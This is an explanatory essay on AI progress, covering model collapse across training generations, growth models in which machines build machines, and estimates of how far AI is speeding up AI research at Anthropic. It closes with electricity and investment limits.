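As more of the text on the internet comes from AI, developers risk training new models on the output of old ones. If they do this repeatedly, the models can decay, which researchers call model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) treats it as a large version of Kirby and colleagues' experiment, in which each person learned an artificial language from the previous person's answers.

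Researchers ran two models with 7 billion weights through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The decay therefore passed only through the text, as it would between human learners who each start with a similar brain.

Rare features of language disappeared first. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had lost 68 per cent of their diversity, compared with 12 per cent for the most common quarter. Uncommon irregular verbs became regular. For example, "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

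Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47, as it might if the language were becoming more regular, and then fell to 0.31. The early rise is their best evidence for the comparison with human culture, because they would expect ordinary statistical decay to lower the score from the start.

The researchers then tried keeping only 70 per cent of the passages in each generation. Choosing them at random made almost no difference, and the score still fell to 0.33. But when a larger model chose the passages that conveyed information best, the score was 0.48 after ten generations. Removing duplicate words had a similar effect in Kirby and colleagues' experiment.

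This agrees with the result from POLIS that selection matters more than the amount of material. However, the filter still relied indirectly on human writing, because the larger model had learned from human text. It also only slowed some of the losses, and irregular verb forms still declined by 15 per cent. Developers don't have to discard human writing as this experiment did, and Guo and colleagues cite research in which keeping the original data and adding new model output to it prevented collapse. Model collapse is therefore a danger when training is careless, but it doesn't show that AI systems can't learn from one another's work.

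### Machines that can make more machines

Returns to capital diminish in Solow's model because each worker can use only so many machines. A weaving firm avoids this limit if it can buy a machine to operate each loom, since a second loom and its operating machine then add as much cloth as the first pair.

If machines can do all the work and can also be used to build more machines, output is proportional to capital, as in the model that Jones describes. We can write output as *BK*, where *K* is the value of all machines and *B* is how much each unit of machinery produces in a year. With the saving rate *s* and the rate of wear δ from Solow's model, the economy grows each year by

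*sB* − δ

Suppose people invest 25 per cent of output and 20 per cent of machines wear out each year, because chips don't last long.

| Yearly output per £1 of machines | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| £0.80 | 0% | Never |
| £1.00 | 5% | 14 years |
| £1.50 | 17.5% | 4.3 years |
| £2.00 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Here a one-time improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in an ordinary economy it would only raise the level of income. If the machines also do research, *B* keeps rising and growth keeps speeding up. This restores Kremer's loop, because higher output again leads to more workers and so to more ideas. A company can spend its revenue on more chips and have more AI workers within months, while a child takes about twenty years to join the workforce.

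In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used arguments like this to assess whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent recently. He thought this was plausible, though far from certain, this century if AI could replace human workers in general.

The result depends heavily on machines being able to do everything. Suppose a tenth of the work still requires people. Even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly and for free, output can rise only tenfold. A tenfold rise over ten years is still growth of 26 per cent a year. With a bottleneck of this size, growth could not keep speeding up forever, but it could be far faster than usual for a decade.

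Land and minerals could have a similar effect. If they account for a tenth of output and their supply is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by 87 per cent instead of 100, so returns to capital diminish again. Better technology could still outweigh this, as it did for land in the nineteenth century.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation. They found most unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour. They also thought high confidence was unwarranted, mainly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks will matter.

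### How much faster labour speeds up research

A more recent dispute is about how much AI progress speeds up when AI researchers become more productive. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so a team that plans an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's estimate that its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood's guess is that working about 5 times as fast would be enough, and it thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8 times.

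If progress rises with a constant power of the speed of labour, these estimates imply very different effects for staff who are four times as productive:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up in labour needed to double progress | Progress when labour is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

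The dispute is partly about what "productive" means. Someone who produces four times as much of one kind of work isn't necessarily four times as fast at their whole job.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that its staff added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, concludes that each researcher's total output at least doubled. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

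Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work. If output is proportional to the square root of the product of coding and other work, 8 times as much code produces about 2.8 times as much research. But if every project needs the two in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their projects, and therefore their code, even if coding took no time. In that case, an eightfold rise in code means either that other work was a much smaller part of the job or that people now write more code per useful result. A comment on Kwa's note suggests the second explanation for product development, where teams can now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

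Demirer, Musolff and Yang found something similar among programmers, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. With a 180 per cent rise, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software, but downloads didn't match the rise in releases, which suggests that users didn't value the improvements enough to install more.

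People's own estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made them work 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated such gains before.

Experiments would normally be a better guide, but they have become difficult to run. METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part in a study that required them to do some work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate AI's effect. Timing a task is also unreliable when a developer has several agents working on different things at once.

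### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure how much of this research AI does. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company released the figure alongside measures meant to show the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

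The share of work that AI leads differs from the resulting gain in speed. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none, the researchers could do about 35 per cent more. If AI led 90 per cent of the work in this way, output would rise tenfold, and at 95 per cent, twentyfold. Most of the gain would therefore come from automating the last part of the job, which may also be the hardest. This simple calculation leaves out any help that Claude gives with tasks that people still lead.

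Deciding what to try next is one of the harder parts of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step was as good as the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is a marked improvement in five months, though choosing a step within a project is easier than choosing which project is worth doing.

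The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

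Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than others.

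METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raises its pace by roughly two thirds. That fits reasonably well with the company's own assessment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

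This is decent evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. It is weaker evidence that the speedup will be self-reinforcing, since that requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner even as ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

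Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share rose very quickly between February and August, but six months is a short period from which to predict that the remaining tasks will be automated.

### Electricity and investment

If AI could do all of this research, computing power might become the main limit, and its supply depends on chips, electricity and money. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace.

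In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies growth of nearly 15 per cent a year. If demand grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 16 years for data centres to need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024. More efficient chips could delay this, and new power stations will add to the supply. Global supply is therefore unlikely to stop AI from growing in the next few years, but local shortages could slow it sooner, because data centres are concentrated in a few places and new power lines take years to build.

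The agency estimated that investment in data centres was about $500 billion in 2024, nearly twice the 2022 figure. That was less than half of 1 per cent of world output, so it could still grow a lot. In the example of an economy run by machines, people invested 25 per cent of output in the machines.

Investors will keep paying only if they expect AI to earn enough. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Very few companies of this size have grown so fast, but their revenue is still small compared with yearly spending on data centres. Some of that spending serves other customers and some should pay off over several years, but much of it is a bet that revenue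 will keep growing quickly.
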